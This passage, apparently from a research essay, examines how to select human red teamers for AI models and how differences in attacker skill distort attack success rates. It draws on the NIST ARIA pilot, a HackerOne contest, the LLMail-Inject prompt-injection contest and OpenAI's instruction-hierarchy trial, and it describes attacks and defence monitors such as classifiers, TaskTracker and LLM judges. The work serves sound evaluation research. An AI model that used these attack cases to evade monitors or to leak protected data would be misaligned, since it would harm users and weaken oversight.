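| Failures sought | Spoilers, unsuitable food, false travel facts | Six categories of real risk |
| Way of working | Individual scores | Two teams |
| Other duties | None known | Judging whether NIST's list of risks was useful |

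The qualifier's scenarios were harmless stand-ins. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) explain in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* that they were meant to remove hazardous content, such as facts about biological materials, but keep the behaviour people use to extract it. This is a sensible way to test strangers safely, and it probably measures persuasion and patience. It can't measure specialist knowledge, because knowing biology doesn't help someone get a model to reveal how a sitcom ends.

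Language is a clearer mismatch. The plan was to run every scenario in English, but some findings reported in the follow-up depended on other languages, including Marathi and Telugu. Someone who could find those failures might have scored only average on the qualifier.

A score based on the number of failures also depends on how much time people spend testing. NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation*, a set of slides for the pilot's red teamers, encouraged people to test the scenarios several times and listed the number and types of failures, the success rate and the number of conversational turns as measures. Kennedy and colleagues don't explain how these became a ranking. If the number of failures counted most, someone who found two an hour for 20 hours, or 40 in total, would have ranked above someone who found four an hour for five hours, or 20 in total. In a two-day exercise where both worked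 the same hours, the second person would find twice as many.

It is also unclear how reliable the scores were. NIST's graders often couldn't decide whether a rule had been broken. The pilot report from NIST (2025) covers only 508 graded conversations across all types of testing, barely more than one for each of the 457 people who enrolled. Either few of them did much testing, or most of the qualifier's conversations are not among the 508.

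The pilot included a questionnaire that could provide a useful second predictor. Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had succeeded, and whether they had started with a strategy and had to adapt it. A programme could compare people's claimed successes with the graders' verdicts, then check whether those who judged themselves accurately went on to do better work.

### Why the top 30 can't settle it

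Even if every finding in the follow-up had one clear author, the correlation between the 30 people's qualifier scores and their findings would probably be weak because of range restriction, which is the weakening of a correlation when everyone in the sample has similar scores. For example, height may be a poor predictor of who plays best among professional basketball players, although it greatly affects a person's chances of becoming a professional.

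Say the true correlation between qualifier scores and later findings is 0.5 across all 457 people, and that both follow a bell curve. The top 30 are the top 6.6%, so they all scored at least 1.5 standard deviations above average. Their scores vary much less than the whole group's, with a standard deviation only 0.39 times as large. The correlation among them is

restricted correlation = *r* × *u* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

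where *r* is the correlation in the full group and *u* is the ratio of the two standard deviations. With *r* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.39, this gives 0.195 ÷ 0.888, or about 0.22.

A correlation of 0.22 is too small to detect reliably with 30 people. The observed correlation would have to reach 0.36 to be significant by the usual standard, and it would do so only about one time in five. An 80% chance of detecting it would require around 160 people. If the organisers had instead drawn 30 people at random from the full 457, the correlation would have stayed at 0.5, and the chance of detecting it would have been 81%.

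An analyst who observed 0.22 among the top 30 could also use the formula in reverse to estimate the correlation for the full group, but the correction increases the uncertainty along with the estimate. The 95% interval around 0.22 runs from −0.15 to 0.54. After correction it runs from −0.37 to 0.86, so the qualifier could be an excellent predictor or could tend to favor weaker red teamers.

If many people signed up but never started, the enrolment figures make the qualifier look more selective than it was. Even if only 200 took part, the restricted correlation would be 0.25 instead of 0.22, so the conclusion would be much the same.

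A test can be valuable even when a study like this can't detect its value. If the true correlation were 0.5, the top 30 would perform nearly one standard deviation better in the follow-up than the average entrant would, so the organisers would have been right to choose them.

The organisers could have gathered some evidence of whether the test predicts performance by inviting a mixed group, such as the top 20 scorers and ten people drawn at random from the other 437. Under the same assumptions, the top scorers would do about 1.1 standard deviations better than the random ten, and the organisers would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The group's average performance would be about 0.3 standard deviations lower than with the top 30, but the organisers would have to accept that loss only once to learn whether to keep using the test. NIST published a planning manual for evaluations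 of this kind in September 2026, so other organisers may have a chance to try a mixed group.

### The HackerOne contest

A contest in September 2025 included low scorers, unlike NIST's follow-up. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, organised it with Hack The Box, a security training company. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) analysed the results in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*. Over ten days, entrants attempted 11 challenges, such as making a chatbot reveal protected data. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one challenge. The last challenge was by far the hardest and required several steps to get around an application's access controls.

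Bozdemir and colleagues report that 73 of the 124 entrants with at least ten solves solved the last challenge, compared with one of the 93 with fewer. The count of solves includes the last challenge, so solving it could have moved an entrant into the first group. This makes the comparison weaker evidence than it appears that success on easy challenges predicts success on a hard one.

The published counts make it possible to remove the overlap. Of the 124 entrants, 72 solved all 11 challenges, so the other 52 solved exactly ten. Since 73 solved the last challenge, one of those 52 must have solved it and missed an earlier one. Moving that entrant to the other group leaves 123 who solved all ten earlier challenges.

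| Result on the ten earlier challenges | Entrants | Started the last challenge | Solved it | Solved, of all entrants | Solved, of those who started |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved all ten | 123 | 123 | 72 | 59% | 59% |
| Missed at least one | 94 | 47 | 2 | 2% | 4% |

The correction hardly changes the result. If a programme had used the first ten challenges as a test and required a perfect score, it would have kept 72 of the 74 people who could solve the last one. It would also have admitted 51 who couldn't, with no way to rank the 123 who passed, so a selective programme would need harder questions.

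Persistence could explain much of the gap. Half of the people who had missed an earlier challenge never started the last one, perhaps because they ran out of time or interest. Excluding them narrows the gap only slightly, to 59% versus 4%. But this doesn't fully account for persistence, because starting a challenge takes one click, and some people may have worked on it for days while others looked at it once.

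If everyone had the same 4.3% chance of solving the last challenge in each hour they worked on it, 59% of people who spent 20 hours on it would solve it, compared with 4% of those who spent one hour. These match the published rates, so a difference in effort alone could produce the gap. A twentyfold difference in average effort may be unlikely, so skill probably explains some of the gap, but we can't tell how much from the counts. Records of how long each entrant worked on each challenge would help separate skill from effort.

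Organisers may want to reward persistence as well as skill. Gray Swan says it gave prizes in the British-sponsored challenge for "effective techniques and persistence". A developer that pays for findings needn't care whether they come from talent or long hours, but one that pays by the hour does, because someone who solves puzzles slowly in their spare time will be expensive.

Some of the 217 results may also belong to groups, since Bozdemir and colleagues call the same entries both "players" and "teams". If two people split the challenges, their combined score would overstate what either could do alone.

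### Is a puzzle like an unknown failure?

The HackerOne data can show at most that performance on some puzzles predicts performance on another. The same organisers set all 11 challenges, and entrants attempted them on the same platform within ten days. Such a result would be closer to evidence of reliability than of predictive validity. Evidence of predictive validity would be that the 123 people with perfect scores later found more failures in real products than the other 94.

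A contest puzzle leaves out some of the hardest parts of red teaming. Its author already knows a solution, as with a planted failure, and the platform immediately confirms a success. A red teamer attacking a new model has to decide where to look, recognise a failure that nobody has described, and judge when to give up. Someone who is very good at getting past a known safeguard may still not notice that a model gives subtly dangerous medical advice.

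Candidates can also solve puzzles with familiar methods. Bozdemir and colleagues found that a few well-known tactics worked reliably in the contest. A red teamer who didn't know these tactics would be at a serious disadvantage, but a developer can try them automatically and presumably hires people to think of new ones. A test could include a few open-ended tasks in which candidates attack an ordinary model and experts judge whether their ideas are new. Marking these tasks would be slower and less reliable than counting solved puzzles, but the tasks might resemble the job more closely.

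Scores may also depend on how well people use AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared participants' scores in a security contest with their self-rated expertise. Among people who reported little contest expertise but a lot of AI expertise, 64% had intermediate or high scores. Among those who reported neither, 85% completed at most one challenge. Those who reported both did best. People who rate themselves as experts may also differ in other ways, such as how much time they had.

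If red teamers will have AI tools on the job, skill with those tools is worth testing. But a programme that allows the tools in the test and bans them at work selects for a skill it won't use. Banning them only in the test would reject people who could do the job well with help.

### What hiring research suggests

In hiring, a work-sample test asks applicants to do part of the job, as a practice red-teaming exercise does. An influential 1998 review gave such tests an average validity of 0.54, the highest of the common methods in the table below. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered the figure to 0.33 in a 2022 reanalysis, which they report in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023).

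Some estimates in the reanalysis are lower because of newer data, and others because earlier researchers had overcorrected for range restriction. If an employer hires people by their test scores and then studies only those it hired, their scores will vary less than applicants' scores. The observed correlation will then be too low, so researchers adjust it upwards. The same problem would arise with NIST's top 30. But in about 80% of studies, researchers tested existing employees who had not been hired on the basis of that test. These employees' scores probably varied almost as much as applicants' scores would have, so the correlation needed little or no adjustment. If the observed correlation is 0.30, an analyst who wrongly assumes that the employees' scores are only 60% as spread out as applicants' scores will raise it to 0.46.

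The last column of the table converts the new estimates into hiring results, assuming that an employer hires the top fifth of applicants by one method alone and that scores and performance follow bell curves. Hiring at random would give 50%.

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Hires who perform better than the average applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 74% |
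| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 73% |
| Work-sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 69% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 61% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 54% |

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers by a fixed standard. A red-teaming programme could ask applicants how they would approach an unfamiliar application, or have them talk through an attack that failed. Interviews take staff time, so a programme with hundreds of applicants might interview only the 50 who do best on a short test.

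As far as is known, none of the jobs in these studies was AI red teaming, and validity varies from job to job. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the validity of work samples is above 0.21 in about nine settings out of ten. The figure for structured interviews is 0.18, despite their higher average, because their validity varies more. A programme that has never checked its own test might reasonably guess that the test's validity is between 0.2 and 0.45. Such a test would be worth using, but many decisions based on it would be wrong.

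Sackett and colleagues also note that work samples don't suit jobs people learn after they are hired, because beginners have nothing to demonstrate. This could be a serious problem for red teaming if, as Gray Swan's chief executive believes, people from non-technical fields can become competent without years of experience. A test taken on the first day would measure how much practice people have had, and someone with more potential might fail.

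Tests can also make a programme's participants less diverse. In the studies that Sackett and colleagues cite, White test-takers scored on average 0.67 standard deviations higher than Black test-takers on work samples, compared with 0.23 in structured interviews. If 20% of White applicants passed, about 7% of Black applicants would pass with the larger gap and 14% with the smaller one. These figures may not apply to red-teaming tests, but a programme that needs people from different groups to recognise different harms, as the *STAR* study suggested, should check who its test excludes.

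A programme could estimate its test's validity quickly by giving the test to its current red teamers and comparing their scores with their past findings. Most of the hiring studies used this method. If the programme had hired these people through a similar contest, range restriction would again hide much of the correlation. Experience could instead inflate the correlation, since people who have found many failures will have learned things that help them on the test.

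### Entry tests for graders

Other kinds of crowdwork provide evidence on entry tests for graders. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) recruited people on Prolific to compare document summaries. Candidates first judged 20 sample documents that experts had already marked, and 167 of 787 passed.

The researchers kept checking the graders who passed. After every 20 completed samples, they calculated Krippendorff's alpha, the agreement measure used in *STAR*, and reminded graders of the standard whenever alpha fell below 0.70. They also excluded from the final analysis any grader whose scores correlated below 0.60 with the other graders' scores. They therefore did not rely on the entry test alone to keep the grading accurate.

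*Needle in a Haystack* (2022) describes an even stricter process for a similar job on Mechanical Turk. Workers answered qualifying questions and then did a longer task to test their endurance, and only 12 of 200 passed both. These 12 agreed with one another at least as well as experts did, but the researchers acknowledged that the workers might need further calibration to give correct answers.

Both processes seem useful for finding careful graders. Neither result shows that the test predicted accuracy, because the rejected workers didn't do the real task. Agreement is also a poor substitute for accuracy, since repeatedly removing dissenters raises agreement even if some of them were right.

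Entry tests should work better for graders than for attackers. A grader's test can be the job itself, with the same instructions and kind of conversation, and experts can prepare the answers in advance. An attacker's job is closer to writing, where programmes often choose people by their past work, as Sung and colleagues did when they switched from crowdworkers to experienced trivia writers. They still had to check what those writers produced.

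### Does a past record predict better than a test?

An applicant's record in bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws in their products, is a different kind of evidence. Bozdemir and colleagues note that bounties reveal flaws in deployed systems, whereas contests show how skill varies among entrants. A bounty hunter has to find a flaw that may not exist and convince the company that it matters. This is closer to red teaming than solving a puzzle is, and applicants can cite past bounties without doing any new work.

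No published study appears to have compared people's bounty records with their later results in AI red teaming. The comparison would be worth making, but a record is harder to interpret than a test score because people choose their own targets and hours. Suppose Wendy has 12 accepted reports from three years of evenings, while Xavier has six from two months. Xavier's monthly rate is nine times Wendy's. He may be more skilled, or he may have worked full-time or chosen a poorly defended product. Years of experience alone would favour Wendy, but hiring research suggests that they predict very little.

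If Xavier submitted 60 reports to get six accepted, he will create a lot of work for graders. A programme should therefore ask people how many reports they submitted, how many were accepted, and roughly how many hours they spent.

Skill in ordinary software security may not carry over to language models. In the contest described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, only three people reported at least intermediate contest expertise but little or no AI expertise, and two of them completed at most one challenge. Three people are too few to support a conclusion, but their results suggest that a programme shouldn't assume a good record in one field will transfer to the other. Relying on records also favours people who have already had opportunities, and a Telugu speaker with a talent for noticing harmful answers may never have heard of a bug bounty.

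### Paid trials

A programme can avoid much of this guesswork by hiring people for a short paid trial on real targets. The trial measures performance on the job itself, so even a brief one can be more informative than a long test.

In the invented crowd from earlier, a success rate based on *n* attempts has a reliability of *n* ÷ (*n* + 10). The correlation between a score from the real job and a person's true skill on that job is the square root of the score's reliability. If skill on practice targets has a correlation of 0.6 with skill on the real job, the correlation for a practice score is 0.6 times the square root of its reliability.

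| Attempts per person | Test on practice targets | Trial on real targets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 90 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The test's correlation with true skill can't exceed 0.6, however long the test is. A trial's correlation exceeds 0.6 after six attempts. The programme would need its own data to check whether 0.6 is the right figure, but the same reasoning applies to any test that differs from the job.

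The numbers apply to a crowd that succeeds in about a third of its attempts. If only 3% of attempts succeed, as in the 2026 contest on AI agents, an average red teamer who makes 20 attempts has a 54% chance of failing at all of them. A trial on a robust model therefore has to be much longer or include some easier targets. Reviewers can also read the failed attempts to see whether the person tried sensible and varied ideas, although their judgement would need checking like any other grade.

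Trials have other drawbacks. The programme pays some people who turn out to be unsuitable, and it may not want to show an unreleased model to someone it will employ for a week. A released model with recently reported weaknesses would be a safer target. Applicants also take a risk, particularly if they leave other work for a job that may last only a few days, but a trial lets them find out whether they can tolerate reading violent or hateful material before they commit.

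### Who pays for the test?

Unpaid tests look cheap to the organizations that run them because applicants bear most of the cost. Suppose 500 people take a three-hour test for 30 places. They spend 1,500 hours on it, or 50 for each place, and 1,410 of those hours come from the 470 who fail. At $20 an hour, which Anthropic paid its freelancers in 2022, the applicants' time would be worth $30,000.

The programme could instead pay all 500 to take a 20-minute screening test, for about $3,300, and then give 60 of them a ten-hour paid trial, for another $12,000. This would add $15,300 to the programme's costs, but nobody would work for free. The trial would also produce 600 hours of real red teaming, some of which would presumably find failures.

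Contests with prizes fall between paid and unpaid work. Gray Swan awarded money to 161 people in the British-sponsored challenge, which had almost 2,000 participants, so more than nine in ten earned nothing. The prizes came to less than ten cents per attempt. Many participants probably enjoyed the contest or wanted the practice, and they knew the terms. The same arrangement is harder to justify when the contest is also the main way to get a job, or when a company uses the findings of people it rejects.

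Unpaid testing may also make selection worse. People with children, second jobs or slow internet connections have less time, so a long unpaid test partly measures how much time applicants can spare. In the scores, having more time will look like persistence. A programme that can't pay applicants can at least keep the test short, set the same time limit for everyone, and use old models whose failures it already knows, so that it gains nothing from the rejected applicants' work.

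The programme in this example would still need to check its screening test. If it gives 45 of the 60 trial places to the highest scorers and draws the other 15 people at random from everyone else, it can compare the two groups' findings after the first round. If the randomly chosen group does about as well as the highest scorers over several rounds, the programme can drop the test and choose people for trials by lottery.

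## How do differences between red teamers distort conclusions about a model?

When a programme introduces a qualification test, its attack success rate will probably rise even if the model stays the same, because better attackers now make more of the attempts. Suppose strong attackers succeed in 20% of their attempts and weak ones in 4%. If strong attackers make 20% of the attempts before the test and 80% afterwards, the overall success rate rises from 7.2% to 16.8%. A developer that released an equally robust new model in the meantime might conclude that the new model was more than twice as vulnerable as the old one.

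The mix of attackers can also reverse a ranking of models. In this invented example, both groups find model C easier to break than model A, yet attacks on C succeed less often overall.

| Model | Strong attackers succeed | Weak attackers succeed | Attempts by strong attackers | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 4% | 80% | 16.8% |
| B | 20% | 4% | 20% | 7.2% |
| C | 30% | 6% | 20% | 10.8% |

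A programme can correct for this by calculating a rate for each group and giving the groups the same weight on every model. With equal weights, A and B both have a rate of 12% and C has a rate of 18%. The programme has to decide who is strong from results on other targets, because otherwise anyone who happened to attack an easy model would count as strong. Per-worker estimates from a mixed-effects model make the same correction without dividing people into two groups.

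A rate of violations per hour, like a rate per attempt, depends on the red teamers as well as the model. In 2023, Meta measured the robustness of its Llama 2 models by the average number of violations each red teamer produced per hour. This adjusts for crowd size, but if the figure halves between two rounds, either the model has improved or the second crowd works half as fast.

An average over a mixed crowd can also hide what the best attackers can do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that open contests attract many inexperienced people, whose attempts can make human attackers look less effective than they are. For many decisions, the separate figures of 20% and 4% are more useful than an average, because a developer worried about professional criminals needs the first and one worried about casual misuse needs the second.

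### How much do 10,000 attempts tell us?

Attempts by the same red teamer tend to have similar results, because a person may be skilled, reuse the same trick or prefer easy topics. Statisticians measure this similarity with the within-person correlation, which is 0 if a person's attempts are no more alike than attempts by different people, and 1 if each person either always succeeds or always fails.

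Suppose 100 people make 100 attempts each, with a within-person correlation of 0.05. The number of independent attempts that would carry the same information is

10,000 ÷ (1 + (100 − 1) × 0.05) = 10,000 ÷ 5.95 ≈ 1,700

At an average success rate of 10%, even a correlation of 0.05 between attempts by the same person means that people's true success rates have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. An analyst who treated all 10,000 attempts as independent would report a 95% interval of 9.4% to 10.6%, but the correct interval is 8.6% to 11.4%.

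Asking the same people for more attempts adds little information. If each of them made 200, the total would be worth about 1,800 independent attempts, and it could never be worth more than 2,000, however many attempts they made. Spreading the original 10,000 attempts over 200 people would make them worth about 2,900.

Benchmarks have a similar problem when several questions concern the same passage of text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors. The calculation multiplies the distances from the average for each pair of answers in the same group. If answers in a group tend to be right or wrong together, these products are mostly positive and the margin of error grows. On one reading test, the margin of error tripled. Analysts can apply the same method to red teaming by treating each person's results as a group.

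Published results don't always account for differences between red teamers. Dziemian and colleagues gave 95% intervals for the success rates against three types of AI agent in the 2026 contest on hidden instructions.

| Type of agent | Success rate | Published interval | Interval with a within-person correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses software tools | 4.8% | 4.7% to 5.0% | 4.3% to 5.4% |
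| Operates a screen | 3.1% | 3.0% to 3.3% | 2.7% to 3.6% |
| Writes code | 2.5% | 2.4% to 2.6% | 2.1% to 2.9% |

Intervals as narrow as the published ones would require about 210,000 independent attempts, which is most of the attempts in the contest. The published intervals therefore seem to have been calculated as if attempts were independent, even though about 50 people produced 88% of the activity. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes those people each made the same number of attempts and spread them over the three types in proportion to the totals. Tool-using agents would still clearly be the most vulnerable, but the difference between the other two types would be borderline. That comparison is weaker still because the contest had only eight scenarios in which the agent operated a screen, so one or two unusually easy ones could account for the gap.

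### What is a success rate supposed to measure?

Comparing two attack success rates is not valid if they measure different things, even if their margins of error are correct. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, researchers at Microsoft argue that such comparisons often have this flaw. They liken it to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, which would be invalid however many patients took part.

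The paper treats each success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. Two rates support a conclusion about which system is safer if the two probabilities are comparable and each rate measures its own probability accurately. An organiser defines the probability by writing down a threat model, which specifies what counts as a success, which harmful goals the attackers pursue and in what proportions, and the conditions they work under, including their resources and information. The paper's examples are mostly automated attacks, but when the attackers are people, the conditions should also include their skill. To compare models, a developer needs the success rate of a specified group, such as experienced penetration testers with a week to spend, rather than that of whoever turned up.

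The choice of goals can undermine a comparison in the same way. If a model complies with more requests in one category of harm than in another, it may be more vulnerable there, or the requests in that category may be easier to fulfil. The researchers compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another.

Even with a clear threat model, a judge that is equally accurate on two systems can make one look more vulnerable than the other when they are equally vulnerable. In the paper's example, half of all attacks succeed against each system, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the measured success rates are 60% and 46% if the judge counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed attacks as successes on the first system, and 76% and 16% on the second.

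In the study by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation tool made Llama 3 look more vulnerable than Llama 2. It wrongly counted 34 of Llama 3's responses as successful attacks, compared with 11 of Llama 2's.

The Microsoft researchers limit their argument to red teaming that aims to produce comparable numbers. Many exercises only look for examples of what can go wrong, and one confirmed failure proves that a weakness exists, no matter who found it. The two conditions are also sufficient but may not be necessary, so a looser comparison could sometimes be informative. For example, a very large gap in success rates probably means something even if the threat model is vague.

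A threat model specifies which attackers a success rate applies to, but nobody knows exactly who will attack a model after its release, so the real attackers may be different. The researchers also say that mistakes are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the organisers kept very detailed records. For a human crowd, those records should include who made each attempt, because otherwise nobody can calculate clustered standard errors or separate strong attackers from weak ones.

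### When people choose their own targets

In the 2026 contest, participants could switch freely between models, but each saw a different set of random aliases for them. This kept participants from seeking out a famous model or telling one another which alias was weak. They could still notice that their attacks on one model kept succeeding and move all their effort to it.

Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that effort was uneven but argue that the differences in robustness are real. Most models faced a similar number of people, and attacks didn't clearly succeed more often against the models that faced more. This suggests that crowd size didn't distort the results much, but the crowds could still have differed in skill. For example, two models could each face 150 people while the five best attackers spent most of their time on one of them.

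If strong attackers succeed five times as often as weak ones on every model, differences in the mix of strong and weak attackers can make the attack success rates of two equally robust models differ by at most a factor of five. The success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 times the rate against Claude Opus 4.5, so the mix is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 1.3% and 1.0%. Two equally robust models could differ by that much if strong attackers made 73% of the attempts on Haiku and 50% of those on Sonnet.

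Rerunning the same attacks on every model removes differences in who attacked what. When the organisers reran successful attacks from the contest, Opus 4.5 was again the most robust model, with 2.5% of them working on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the most vulnerable in the contest by a wide margin, but only 45% of the rerun attacks worked on it, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL and 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Gemini ranked below those two even though more of the rerun attacks had originally succeeded against it than against any other model, which should have raised its rate.

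Gemini may have attracted unusually effective attackers in the contest. But the rerun also weighted the scenarios differently, because it used at most nine attacks for each combination of model and scenario. The change in the models' order therefore doesn't prove that differences between attackers were responsible.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) changed the score to account for teams choosing their own targets. In the contest, 839 participants wrote emails intended to make an AI assistant send a message without its user's permission. Teams in the main phase could choose among 40 combinations of scenario, model and defence. They often worked on one combination until an attack succeeded, then tried the same attack on others. A team might fail 499 times against one defence, succeed on the 500th attempt, and then beat another defence on the first. Its raw success rates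 would be 0.2% and 100%, although the two defences might be equally strong.

The researchers therefore used a team success rate, which is the number of teams that beat a combination divided by the number that tried it. When the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini and attackers also had to make it leak a figure from another email, 60% of the teams that tried to get past a text classifier succeeded. The rate was 44% against TaskTracker, which monitors the model's internal activity, and 32% against a language model acting as a judge. Counting each team once also stops a few prolific teams from dominating the result, but it leaves a much smaller sample. If 25 teams had tried each defence, the gap between 44% and 32% could easily be due to chance.

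Team success rates still depend on which teams attempt each defence. Suppose 20 strong teams each have a 60% chance of beating either of two defences, and 80 weak teams each have a 10% chance. If every team tries the first defence, 20% should succeed. If the second discourages all but 20 of the weak teams from trying, 35% of those who try should succeed. The second defence looks worse only because fewer weak teams tried it.

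Abdelnabi and colleagues checked for this by recalculating the rates using only teams that had solved several combinations, and the ranking of defences stayed similar. In the invented example, restricting the comparison to the strong teams would give 60% for both defences. The check is less reliable in practice because the researchers selected teams by their success in the same contest. It also can't correct for differences among strong teams that choose different targets.

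A second check avoids some of these problems. The researchers took 25,323 emails from the main phase that had triggered the assistant's email function and tested each defence on all of them. The classifier caught 60%, the original version of TaskTracker 76% and the judge 99%, so the defences ranked in the same order as before.

Comparing results over time is also difficult because both the attackers and the defences change. In the contest's second phase, the organisers strengthened several defences at once and new teams joined. When the researchers tested the original classifier on emails from that phase, it caught only 42.5%, so the attacks had become harder for it to detect. The fall in successful attacks alone would therefore understate how much better the new defences were than that classifier. The original TaskTracker caught 90% of the new emails, compared with 76% of the old ones, so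 the attacks hadn't become harder for every defence to detect.

### When the programme assigns the targets

Crossed assignment, in which the same people attack every model, removes much of the problem. If Yara is twice as good as Zoe, she raises the success rate on all the models.

Having the same people attack both models makes comparisons more precise. Suppose 100 people make 100 attempts each on each of two models, with an average success rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.05 between attempts by the same person. If a different 100 people attack each model, the difference between the two success rates has a margin of error of about 2.0 percentage points. If the same 100 people attack both, and each person's success rate differs from the average by the same amount on both, the margin falls to 0.8 points. For benchmarks, Miller similarly recommends comparing two models question by question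 when both have answered the same questions.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which OpenAI used a similar arrangement. The company had trained GPT-5 Mini to follow the instruction hierarchy, a rule that a developer's instructions outrank a user's when they conflict. The trial tested whether people could still make the model break this rule and, for example, reveal a secret PIN or use a banned word.

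The 127 red teamers were remote workers in the United States, with qualifications ranging from high-school diplomas to PhDs. Each had ten assignments, which each paired one of three systems with one of 19 types of task. Nobody got the same type of task twice, so people couldn't reuse on one system what they had learned from the same task on another. Usually 17 people attacked each combination.

| System | Tasks in the results | Attempts per task | Tasks with a success | Successes per attempt |
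|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| Retrained version | 265 | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| Retrained version with a monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

In the third system, the model also checked its own answers for violations, and an attack failed if this monitor noticed one.

The payment scheme encouraged people to keep trying on the harder systems. On top of base pay, OpenAI put $30 per person into a pool for each combination, usually $510 in total, and divided it among those who succeeded. If six of 17 people broke a combination, they got $85 each, compared with $255 each if only two did. Splitting the pool also gave people a reason to keep their methods to themselves, which makes the results better evidence of individual ability. People made more attempts on the retrained model than on the original, so the fall from 36.2% to 11.7% can't be due to a lack of effort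 and, if anything, understates the improvement.

Guo and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but their published figures allow a rough calculation. The fall to 11.7% is far too large to be chance. The further fall to 7.1% is less certain. Even if every task is independent, the 95% interval for that difference runs from slightly below zero to about 9.5 percentage points. Accounting for repeated tasks by the same person would barely change either result, since the average person contributed only about two tasks per system.

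The trial's results cover 804 tasks, but ten assignments for each of 127 people would make 1,270, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Missing tasks would distort the comparison if people had abandoned one system more often than another. The three totals are almost equal, which makes a large distortion less likely, but people could still have abandoned different kinds of task on each system. The paper also doesn't say whether OpenAI assigned the combinations at random. If it didn't, an analyst could still adjust for each worker's overall ability, as long as the records identify the workers.

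When a programme assigns targets, red teamers can't follow their own hunches, so they may find fewer unexpected failures. The programme could assign targets part of the time, to compare models, and let people explore the rest of the time.

### What does it mean when nobody finds anything?

When a crowd of red teamers finds nothing, the result is hard to interpret without knowing how skilled they are. For example, say there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain serious weakness, which a strong crowd would find 90% of the time and a weak crowd 20% of the time. If the crowd finds nothing, the chance that the weakness exists falls to about 9% if the crowd is strong, 44% if it is weak, and 31% if it is equally likely to be either.

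When a crowd finds nothing, that also makes it more likely that the crowd is weak, because weak crowds find nothing more often than strong ones. In the last case, the probability rises from 50% to 62%.

The most direct remedy is to give the same red teamers a target that a competent crowd should be able to break. In OpenAI's trial, this target was GPT-5 Mini. The red teamers broke it in more than a third of tasks, so incompetence alone can't explain their low success rate on the retrained versions. A programme could also use an older model with a known record, or a planted failure. Success on such a target doesn't show that the crowd could find every kind of weakness, and estimating how many failures remain unfound is a separate problem.

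In the second phase of the email contest, no team got past all the defences combined when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini. Three teams did so when it ran on Phi-3, a Microsoft model that was generally easier to attack, according to a leaderboard reproduced by Abdelnabi and colleagues. At least some participants could therefore evade the defences, which makes their failure against GPT-4o-mini more informative.

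If 30 independent teams attack a system and all fail, that is still far from proof that the system is secure. The true success rate for teams like them could be as high as about 10%, and a more skilled team might succeed much more often.
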